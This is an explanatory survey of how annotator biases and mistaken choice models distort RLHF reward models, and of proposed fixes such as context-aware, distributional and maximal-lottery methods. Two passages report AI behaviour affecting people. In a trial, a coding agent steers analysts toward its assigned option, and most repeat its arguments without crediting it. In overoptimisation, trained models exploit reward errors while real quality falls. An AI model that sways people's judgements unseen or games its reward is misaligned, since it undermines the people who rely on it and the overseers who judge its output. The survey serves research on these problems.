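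Changing the question is the easiest option, but its effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random jumps, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with. They designed this question to shift answers towards a third model, based on expected final outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model.

These experiments show that wording can change labels even when people know exactly what every outcome is worth. However, they involved small groups and paths on a grid. The difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears when annotators judge single answers, but it would matter more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

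The researchers could check the learned reward functions because they had set the points themselves, but real annotation has no known reward function to check against. Training annotators to follow a rule will make their labels fit a model of that rule better, but this could be because they have stopped using their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgements when they believed a system would learn from them.

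### When an AI system argues for one option

An AI assistant could also influence annotators by recommending an answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a similar situation, in which fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin toss. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

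According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The agent's effect on their final recommendation about the programme was smaller and not statistically significant.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

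Unlike the swaps in Wu's experiment, this influence came before the decision and changed it. But the analysts were not annotators, and following a good argument for a defensible option isn't necessarily a mistake. The result is most relevant to annotation when an AI system comments on the answers before the annotator chooses. Her label might then reflect the system's preference, and a reward model would learn that preference as if it were hers.

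### Which laboratory effects appear in annotation

| Effect | Evidence from annotation |
|---|---|
| People defend choices they didn't make | Yes, in written explanations, but not in the labels |
| Ratings and choices disagree | Yes, though the size is uncertain |
| Wording changes answers | Yes, but only for a few prompts and in small experiments with a game |
| The same person answers differently on another occasion | Yes, but how often is unclear |
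| The order of two answers changes the preference | Yes for AI judges, but only inferred for people in these studies |
| A third answer changes the preference between two others | Inferred from products and gambles |
| People rescale ratings to fit the current batch | Inferred from learning experiments |
| Expectations change the gap in value between two answers | Inferred from prospect theory |
| People judge a conversation mainly by its worst and final moments | Inferred from brief unpleasant experiences |

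Developers most need to know how often an annotator reverses her choice when she sees the same two answers again. If each label has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, she will reverse her choice with probability $2e(1-e)$. A reversal rate of 27% would imply that about 16% of labels are wrong. The margin in Wu's smaller model halved at this level, but the comparison is rough because Wu added errors to a dataset that already contained some.

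## What goes wrong when a reward model assumes the wrong model of choice

If annotators' labels depend on how developers ask for them, a reward model that ignores this will learn the wrong scores. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between how people choose and how a learning method assumes they choose.

Suppose annotators judge two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. When they see the answers side by side, 70% prefer A, perhaps because they notice that B leaves something out. When they rate each answer separately, 60% give B the higher rating. A developer pools equal numbers of labels from the two settings and fits a Bradley–Terry model.

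| Labels | Share favouring A | Fitted gap, $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 70% | 0.85 |
| Rated separately | 40% | −0.41 |
| Pooled equally | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled gap is wrong for both settings, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. With 1,000 labels, its 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.33. With 100,000 labels, it runs from 0.19 to 0.21, so the developer becomes more confident in a value that still doesn't describe choices in either setting. The ranking also depends on the mix of labels. If fewer than a third came from side-by-side comparisons, the reward model would rank B first, even though the annotators' preferences hadn't changed.

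Training the AI system on these scores magnifies the differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the formula for the system that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the chance that the starting system gives answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies every gap between scores by ten. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting system gives them equally often, the trained system would give A 99.98% of the time with the side-by-side scores, 1.7% with the separate ones and 88% with the pooled ones.

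### Similar answers split the vote

A reward model can go wrong even when every annotator has perfectly consistent values. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when annotators pick the best of several answers and some answers are nearly the same.

In a version of their example, 60% of people want a short answer, 40% want a detailed one, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the kind they want. Annotators see two short answers and one detailed answer. The people who want a short answer split evenly, so each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the detailed one gets 40%. Under Luce's rule, the detailed answer's reward is then higher than each short answer's by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. If annotators had compared one short answer with one detailed answer, the short one's reward would have been higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The extra short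 answer reverses the result because the reward model assumes IIA and the population as a whole violates it.

Xu and colleagues work out when this happens in general. Let $n$ be the number of answers in each set and $\zeta$ the chance that the starting system writes the kind of answer the majority wants. Among sets that contain both kinds, the average share of answers of the majority's kind is

$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

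If the majority's share of the population is below $F$ and $n$ is at least 3, the reward model favours the minority's answer. With $\zeta = 0.8$ and four answers per set, $F$ is 0.66, so this happens even when the majority is 60% of the population. The majority's votes are split among more answers when the starting system more often gives the majority what it wants. Xu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, with enough data, the trained system gives the minority's answer almost every time, though in their version of RLHF the penalty for drifting from the starting system also counts for less as the dataset grows.

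With two answers, $F$ is always one half, and a majority is always larger than that. Standard reward models use pairwise comparisons, so they avoid this error.

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a reward model built from a small language model, using answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, and its instructions asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing when the model was trained on sets of one concise answer and three informative ones.

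If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) held, adding two informative answers would have cut the concise answer's share from 30% to 12.5%. The share stayed at about 30%, so training gave concise answers a higher score to account for it. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, so it shows that the error can occur in a working reward model but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice from a larger set into pairs might be more robust. In the example with two short answers and one detailed one, splitting doesn't help if annotators mark only their favourite. Out of 100 annotators, the 40 who pick the detailed answer each give it two wins, one over each short answer, and the 60 who pick a short answer each give it one win over the detailed answer. The detailed answer wins 80 to 60, which produces the same wrong gap of 0.29. If annotators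 rank all three answers instead, the short answers win 120 to 80 and the gap is correct.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't protect every training method either. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a system's output reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. If 60% of people prefer a short answer to a detailed one, training makes each short answer 1.5 times as probable as each detailed one. But there are usually many more ways to word a detailed answer. With 10 short wordings and 100 detailed ones, the total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the system gives a short answer 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that a related method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), has the same flaw.

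### Separating values from biases

To correct a reward model for annotators' biases, a developer has to know which part of a choice comes from bias and which part from value. Imagine that answer A is longer than answer B and that annotators prefer it 69% of the time. If length sways them by an amount $b$ that has nothing to do with how good the answers are, then

$$\ln\frac{0.69}{0.31} \approx 0.8 = (r_A - r_B) + b.$$

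Answer A could be better by 0.8 with no bias, the two answers could be equally good with a bias of 0.8 toward A, or A could be worse by 0.8 with a bias of 1.6 toward A. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels for this pair wouldn't show which is correct.

This is a simple case of a result that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves for behaviour in general. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all her biases and mistakes and turns $R$ into behaviour. An observer who can predict everything she will do in an environment still knows only the combination $p(R)$. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner turns it into what she does. Whatever an AI system then does for her, its loss is at least half the worst possible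 loss under at least one of these reward functions.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that it doesn't help here. Any such description must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

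- She wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

A sensible explanation, in which she has ordinary goals and particular biases, is probably longer because it has to separate the goals from the biases. Even if an observer found it, reversing both the goals and the planner would give another explanation of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite and is extremely bad at getting it. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the right explanation short.

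Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or biases, which can't come from observing behaviour alone. They mention work that relies on two such assumptions: that people are close to noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often, and that researchers can learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is already known.

A developer could use the second assumption to estimate the bias towards length by showing annotators pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length. If they choose the longer answer 62% of the time, $b$ is about 0.49, and A is better than B by only 0.31. But to judge the test answers equally good, the developer has to assume that length has no value in itself. An annotator who likes long answers would disagree, and her labels couldn't show which of them is right.

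The Bradley–Terry model also makes a normative assumption by setting $b$ to zero in every comparison. Developers can't avoid making some normative assumption, but some are much more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share many of the assumptions they use to understand each other.

### Which mistakes do no harm

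Most research on wrong assumptions about how people choose comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions. Researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This is Luce's rule applied to actions, so the results are also relevant to reward models.

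*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows how far people can depart from this rule before an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong reward. It uses two standards of correctness. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

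The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard as long as the person is always most likely to take the best action. It meets the stronger standard only if its only error is in $\beta$. Assuming that people always choose the best action is much riskier. That assumption fails the weaker standard if it is wrong at all, and it fails the stronger one even when it is correct, because someone who never makes a mistake never shows how much worse the other actions are.

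The difference between the standards matters for RLHF. If three answers have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and a bias gives them scores of 3, 1 and 0, the best answer still comes first. But a system that always gives the middle answer has a higher average true value than one that alternates between the best and the worst (2 against 1.5), and a lower average score (1 against 1.5). The bias wouldn't affect a system that could always give the best answer. But because of the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF usually has to choose between imperfect mixtures of answers, so it needs something close to the stronger standard.

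None of the standard models of choice is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Someone who multiplies rewards by 0.8 for each step of delay will take 10 points now over 12 points one step later, because the later reward is worth only 9.6 to her. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.95 will conclude that the later reward is less than about 10.5 points, when it is actually 12. The models are also not robust to mistakes about what each action leads to. These errors matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks than for single answers. But Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward to give exactly the same best policies as the true one, and they expect that a slightly wrong discount rate would still give roughly the right policies.

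### When small mistakes stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, an almost correct model of people can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, the paper proves that someone's behaviour can be as close as we like to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

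Their proof relies on a bias that happens to affect the one choice the observer sees. Suppose a person turns a dial to any number from 0 to 1, and the observer sees her choose 0.7. People with one particular goal are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.7. The interval is so narrow that the model is still almost exactly right about their behaviour overall. But the observer's only data point falls inside it, so an observer who relies on the model gets a badly wrong idea of her goal.

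Real biases don't target the exact actions that happen to be in a dataset. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under this condition,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times D,$$

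where $D$ measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the model in the situations she encounters, and $c$ measures how sharply the probability of her choices changes with the reward. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so better models of people come with better guarantees.

For a single Bradley–Terry gap, $c$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, where $p$ is the probability of preferring A. If preferences are never more lopsided than 90–10, $c$ is 0.09 and the squared error is at most about 22 times $D$. If they can reach 99–1, the limit rises to about 200 times $D$. The condition also has to hold for the way people really choose, which developers don't know. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

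In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the simulated people became more short-sighted or more mistaken about the effects of their actions. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the imitation, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and the researchers knew exactly which behaviour the model should approach, whereas someone modelling annotators would not.

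### Biases that reveal what people want

If an observer models a bias correctly, it can be easier to learn what a biased person wants than what a rational person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this for simulated people who were short-sighted, optimistic or biased in several other ways, but not for those who were loss averse.

In one of their simulations, a driver changes lanes. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so an observer can't infer her preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver who badly wants to go fast tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less about speed merges normally. The observer had to identify the driver's preferences from four possible sets. On the measure used, where lower is better, guessing scores 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 with drivers who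 planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 with five and 0.69 with three.

Random error can be informative too, since the Bradley–Terry model relies on it to measure the distance between scores.

The benefit disappears when the observer mistakes a bias for random error. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes she saw both will infer that she doesn't much care about the larger reward. Chan and colleagues found that this mistake could leave the observer worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming random error.

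These results seem less reassuring than those of Hong and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Chan and colleagues included strong biases that the standard model doesn't describe even approximately. Chan and colleagues also simulated one known bias at a time, whereas real people have several at once.

### Options the person never considered

The observer may also be wrong about what someone was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

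Freedman and colleagues simulated five versions of this mistake in simple grid worlds, where a robot watched someone choose a route and then planned its own. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option available to the person? | Average loss |
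|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and some others | Yes | 0.00 |
| All of the person's options and some others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and some others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, but a few very large losses raised the average in the last row. In one such case, a person had only bad routes to choose from, all crossing lava, and took the one with slightly less of it. The robot's list of her options left out the other routes and included shorter ones with less lava that she couldn't have taken. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is more likely to include the options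 the person rejected.

In a standard RLHF comparison, the developer knows which two answers the annotator was shown, although the annotator may not have read both to the end. Unread answers are a more serious problem when developers learn from ordinary use. For example, suppose an AI system suggests three replies to customer service workers, who each pick one to send. The replies have Luce weights of 1, 1 and 4, so the third is the best. Half the workers read all three and choose the third two thirds of the time. The other half read only the first two and choose between them at random. Each reply then gets exactly a third of the choices. A reward model that assumes everyone read all three would score them equally, although the third should be ahead by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

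### How these errors appear in language models

When a reward contains a consistent error, a language model trained on it can learn the behaviour that the error rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes how answers get longer when a reward model is biased towards length and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is too weak. It also describes a broader pattern called overoptimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising as training moves it further from its starting point, but the real quality of its answers rises at first and then falls.

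The same survey discusses preference collapse, which can occur even when the scores fit the labels perfectly. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, Bradley–Terry scores can record that split. But without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the system that earns the most reward always gives the answer with the highest score, so it never gives the detailed one.

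Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training, which can miss errors in the assumed model of choice. In the example that pooled two kinds of label, the held-out labels would come from the same mix, so 55% of them would favour A, as the reward model predicts. A reward model trained on sets of one concise answer and three informative ones could also correctly predict choices from similar sets. Xu and colleagues' test exposed the error because it used pairs instead.

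## Ways to build human choice behaviour into reward models

Developers can respond to these errors by keeping one score per answer but using a better model of how people choose, or by making the score depend on a stated context. They can also give each answer several numbers, or drop scores and learn only which of two answers people prefer. Some researchers argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. Most of these designs change what the reward model represents or how labels are interpreted, unlike Kahneman–Tversky Optimization or training annotators to fit a model.

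### Fitting a model of how people choose

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two uses of decision research. A forward model predicts what someone will do from her goals and beliefs, while an inverse model infers her goals and beliefs from what she does. A standard reward model infers rewards from labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula as its forward model. A developer could keep this method but replace that formula with a forward model that includes known biases.

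In the earlier example of two answers worth 7 and 5, a Bradley–Terry model would produce a larger score gap when annotators had expected higher quality. A model that included prospect theory's value function and the annotators' expectations could recover the values 7 and 5 whether expectations were high or low. But the developer would need to know what the annotators expected, which their labels don't show.

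The forward model also has to be accurate in new situations. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles from data on 90 pairs. Models by psychologists and economists usually beat standard machine learning methods. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. More data therefore helps, but a model trained on one kind of choice may fail on another. Neither competition involved comparing pieces of text.

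*DeepHalo* (2026) introduces a neural network that lets the options in a set change one another's appeal, so it can represent the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. When options are identified only by name, the network can approximate any pattern of context-dependent choice. This flexibility is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show which part of the pattern is utility. In the earlier decoy example, A's score rose by 0.46 relative to B's when people also saw the decoy. This could be because A and B are equally good and the decoy inflates A's score, or because A really is better by that amount and people overlook this unless the decoy is there. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so the developer has to decide whether the choices made with the decoy or those made without it reflect what people really want.

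Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest narrowing the possible explanations of people's behaviour by assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this assumption, a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a quick one. The assumption also makes it implausible that a person always aims for the opposite of her goals, one of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule out from behaviour alone. Their argument still stands, because resource rationality is also an assumption that behaviour alone can't establish. The assumption is reasonable, but it will mislead developers where people's mistakes don't save effort.

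### Measuring the strength of a preference

The Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how often people disagree, but most datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) adds other signs of strength, such as how quickly the annotator chose. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some annotators are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of response times within each group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator.

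The method ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest. Let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers, in that order. The model gives the ranking a probability of

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{d_j}}{e^{d_j} + e^{d_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{d_k} + 1},$$

and training adjusts the scores to raise it. The 1 in the denominator represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. It pushes every gap above zero, so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.

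Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. If their score gaps are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 respectively, the ranking from fastest to slowest has a probability of about 16%. If all three gaps are 1.0, the probability is about 9%. Training therefore gives the fastest choice a larger gap than the slowest. With a single comparison, the formula becomes $e^d/(e^d + 1)$ for a score gap of $d$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

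In simulations, this method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. But response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. This may be because the times included rating and justifying each choice. The annotators also marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these labels improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was the most useful signal. With it, accuracy improved by 3.0 points, and the reward model matched the standard one with about 30% fewer pairs.

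However, annotators can all agree on a preference that none of them holds strongly. For example, all four may reject an answer over a typo that none of them cares much about. A bias that all four share, such as a taste for long answers, would also look like a strong preference. Agreement seems to help mainly by improving the estimate of how people would vote, which the Bradley–Terry score already represents.

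Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger claim for response times. They want a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples of her choices, without retraining. They prove that a simple transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, can fail at this even with unlimited examples if the examples show only which option she chose. They argue that adding response times solves the problem.

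Their introduction extends the negative result to more powerful transformers, but the proof covers only a network with one simplified layer. This network averages the person's choices and uses a fixed linear rule to turn the average into a prediction, although the true relationship is curved. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the examples are varied enough, ordinary logistic regression can recover her reward function from the same data, so the failure is due to the network, not the labels. Sun and colleagues also report better predictions on data from real people, but the MultiPref results suggest that developers should check whether response times are informative before relying on them.

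### Making the score depend on context

Some preferences change because the task has changed. Suppose 90% of parents prefer a simple explanation of vaccines for a young child, and 90% of medical students prefer a technical one for themselves. If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from the two groups, the reward model gives both explanations the same score. If the model is also given the intended reader, it can score the simple explanation 2.2 higher than the technical one for the child and 2.2 lower for the student.

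Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split preference modelling into identifying the context and judging answers within it. They built datasets in which the better answer changes with the context. Existing preference models did better when given the context but did not take full account of it. Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model for this task, and it judged answers in context better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The right context must still be identified separately, because users often don't say who an answer is for.

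Including the reader in an option's description leaves no context effect to explain. "A simple explanation for a child" and "a simple explanation for a medical student" are then different options, and one utility function can give each a fixed value.

Adding the context doesn't always solve the problem, because a reward model can learn a context effect without removing it. In the earlier example, most annotators favoured A when they saw the answers side by side, but B when they rated each separately. A reward model that takes the method as an input can learn a different reward gap between A and B for each method and predict both kinds of label correctly. The developer still has to choose which gap to use when training the AI system.

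Sometimes that choice is easy. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A when it appears first and 45% prefer it when it appears second. The gaps are 0.41 and −0.20, and the developer can use their average of about 0.10, since nobody thinks the order on the screen makes an answer better. The choice is harder when the context might give an annotator a reason to change her mind, such as when a side-by-side comparison lets her notice that B leaves something out.

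Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use a more structured approach for robots, assuming that context changes how much a feature matters while the person's underlying priorities stay the same. Suppose someone weights safety three times as heavily as speed, and a robot can take a short route past a stove or a longer one around it. The model first adjusts each route's safety for the heat of the stove, then applies the same weights.

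| Route | Safety, hot stove | Safety, cold stove | Speed | Total, hot stove | Total, cold stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Long | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The best route changes even though the priorities stay the same. To teach the adjustment, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from the stove, or that there is no difference.

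With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as other methods to reach the same accuracy. In a study, 12 people used it to teach a robot their own preferences, and they differed in how they thought context should matter. The method needs a list of features, which is easier to write for a robot in a kitchen than for an essay. It also assumes that people's priorities are the same in every context. The road safety experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggests otherwise, because people weighed lives against money differently depending on the question.

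### Giving each answer more than one number

A single score can't show whether everyone thinks an answer is mediocre or half love it and half hate it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell therefore proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does something similar with a fixed set of ratings. Its model gives each rating a probability, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

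$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t),$$

where $p_A(s)$ is the probability that A has rating $s$. In other words, it draws a rating for each answer and checks how often A's is higher. If the ratings are continuous and their distributions all have one particular shape, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose answer A gets a 9 from half of people and a 1 from the rest, while B always gets a 5 and C always gets a 7. A beats each of them half the time, but C always beats B. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this, because it would have to give A the same score as both B and C while scoring C higher than B. Representing each answer by its distribution of scores fits these results exactly, and also captures that A is riskier than B although both average 5.

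However, a distribution can be wide because annotators disagree, because one annotator is inconsistent, or because the reward model has too little data. The formula also draws the two ratings independently, which causes errors when the same people like or dislike both answers. Suppose half of people give an answer an 8 and half give it a 1, and everyone would rate a corrected version one point higher. Everyone prefers the corrected version, but independent draws put it ahead only 75% of the time.

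The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 across four reward model tests, while GPT-4o, the best of the older systems in the comparison, averaged 71.3. The systems differed in their underlying language models and training data, so the gap in scores doesn't show how much the distributions contributed. The researchers also trained some versions on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to give the ratings an absolute meaning, which pairwise labels can't provide, but this barely changed the averages.

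Another option is to keep the scores for different criteria separate. Suppose answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while answer B scores 5 and 7. A has the higher weighted average only if helpfulness gets more than 57% of the weight. If a developer can say only that the weight should be between 40% and 60%, neither answer is clearly better. Now suppose an edit raises A's safety score to 3.5. The edited version scores higher than the original at every weight in that range, but neither it nor B is clearly better. This is the small-improvement pattern, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent.

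Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind because they make hard choices visible. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then combines the values as far as she can, and finally decides. They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it.

An AI system that scores answers on several criteria still has to give one when none is clearly better. If the developer gives each criterion a fixed weight, the scores are combined into one number again. A minimum score avoids this. For example, the system could reject any answer that scores below 6 for safety, however helpful it is. This rule can represent a value that people refuse to trade, but someone has to set the minimum. Annotators' ratings on each criterion can also shift with wording and context, just as overall ratings do.

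### Learning which answer beats which

A developer can also avoid scores entirely. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with pooling people's preferences. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three others rank blue above red above green. If all five compare every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2.

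A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the options by their total wins, so red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. If green weren't in the dataset, blue would beat red by three to two and get the higher score. Pairwise comparisons prevented the vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues described, but they don't prevent this error, in which an unpopular third option changes the result even though nobody saw three colours at once.

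Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose using a voting rule called a maximal lottery. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, let $M_{ij}$ be the number of people who prefer $i$ minus the number who prefer $j$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ for which

$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other set of probabilities } q.$$

No other way of choosing answers beats the lottery on average. If one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always picks that answer, so here it picks blue.

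The rule is most useful when no such answer exists. Suppose 100 people compare three answers. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 20, 40 and 10. For the lottery to be unbeatable, none of the three answers can have an average advantage over it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 20\,p_B - 10\,p_C = 0 \\
\text{B:}\quad & 40\,p_C - 20\,p_A = 0 \\
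\text{C:}\quad & 10\,p_A - 40\,p_B = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is $p_A = 4/7$, $p_B = 1/7$ and $p_C = 2/7$. The system should give A about 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. A Bradley–Terry model would instead score B highest, because B wins 110 comparisons, A wins 105 and C wins 85. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF would always give B, even though 60% of people prefer A to B.

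A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to solve these equations directly. Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The AI system then learns to produce answers that this model predicts people will prefer to those of a rival system, as in a two-player game. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution corresponds to a maximal lottery. They also report that, in controlled experiments, their approach followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

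Another advantage of maximal lotteries for AI systems is that adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change how often the system gives that kind of answer. But they count people and ignore how strongly each person feels. The two people who rank blue last get blue every time, even if the other three barely prefer it to red. Random answers may be a fair compromise when people disagree about which colour is nicest, but when a cycle arises because annotators notice accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another, it would be better to find out which matters for the task.

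Learning from comparisons also doesn't remove biases in the comparisons. If most annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a maximal lottery will favour longer answers. And a model trained on pairs of answers can't show how people's preferences would change if they saw a third.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better models of preference are useful but that preferences are the wrong target for a general AI assistant. People form preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of someone's choices doesn't include why she made them. Her preferences also change as she learns, adapts to her circumstances or is influenced by others, and it isn't obvious which preferences an assistant should serve. Some changes are improvements, while others come from addiction or oppression, and a utility function can't represent that difference.

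They accept reward models for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or helping with maths homework, where people can usually say how much one consideration matters compared with another. For broader tasks, they propose standards that fit the system's role. They think a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects her values and doesn't harm other people. If she has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a rich country without political freedom, the assistant should help her understand the choice without pretending to know which option is better.

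Current practice already resembles this. Developers often ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already teaches systems to follow norms, and that describing the result as a model of anyone's preferences is a mistake.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for the same assumptions in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They argue that these practices commit the field to a narrow economic view in which values are individual, unchanging and reducible to one scale.

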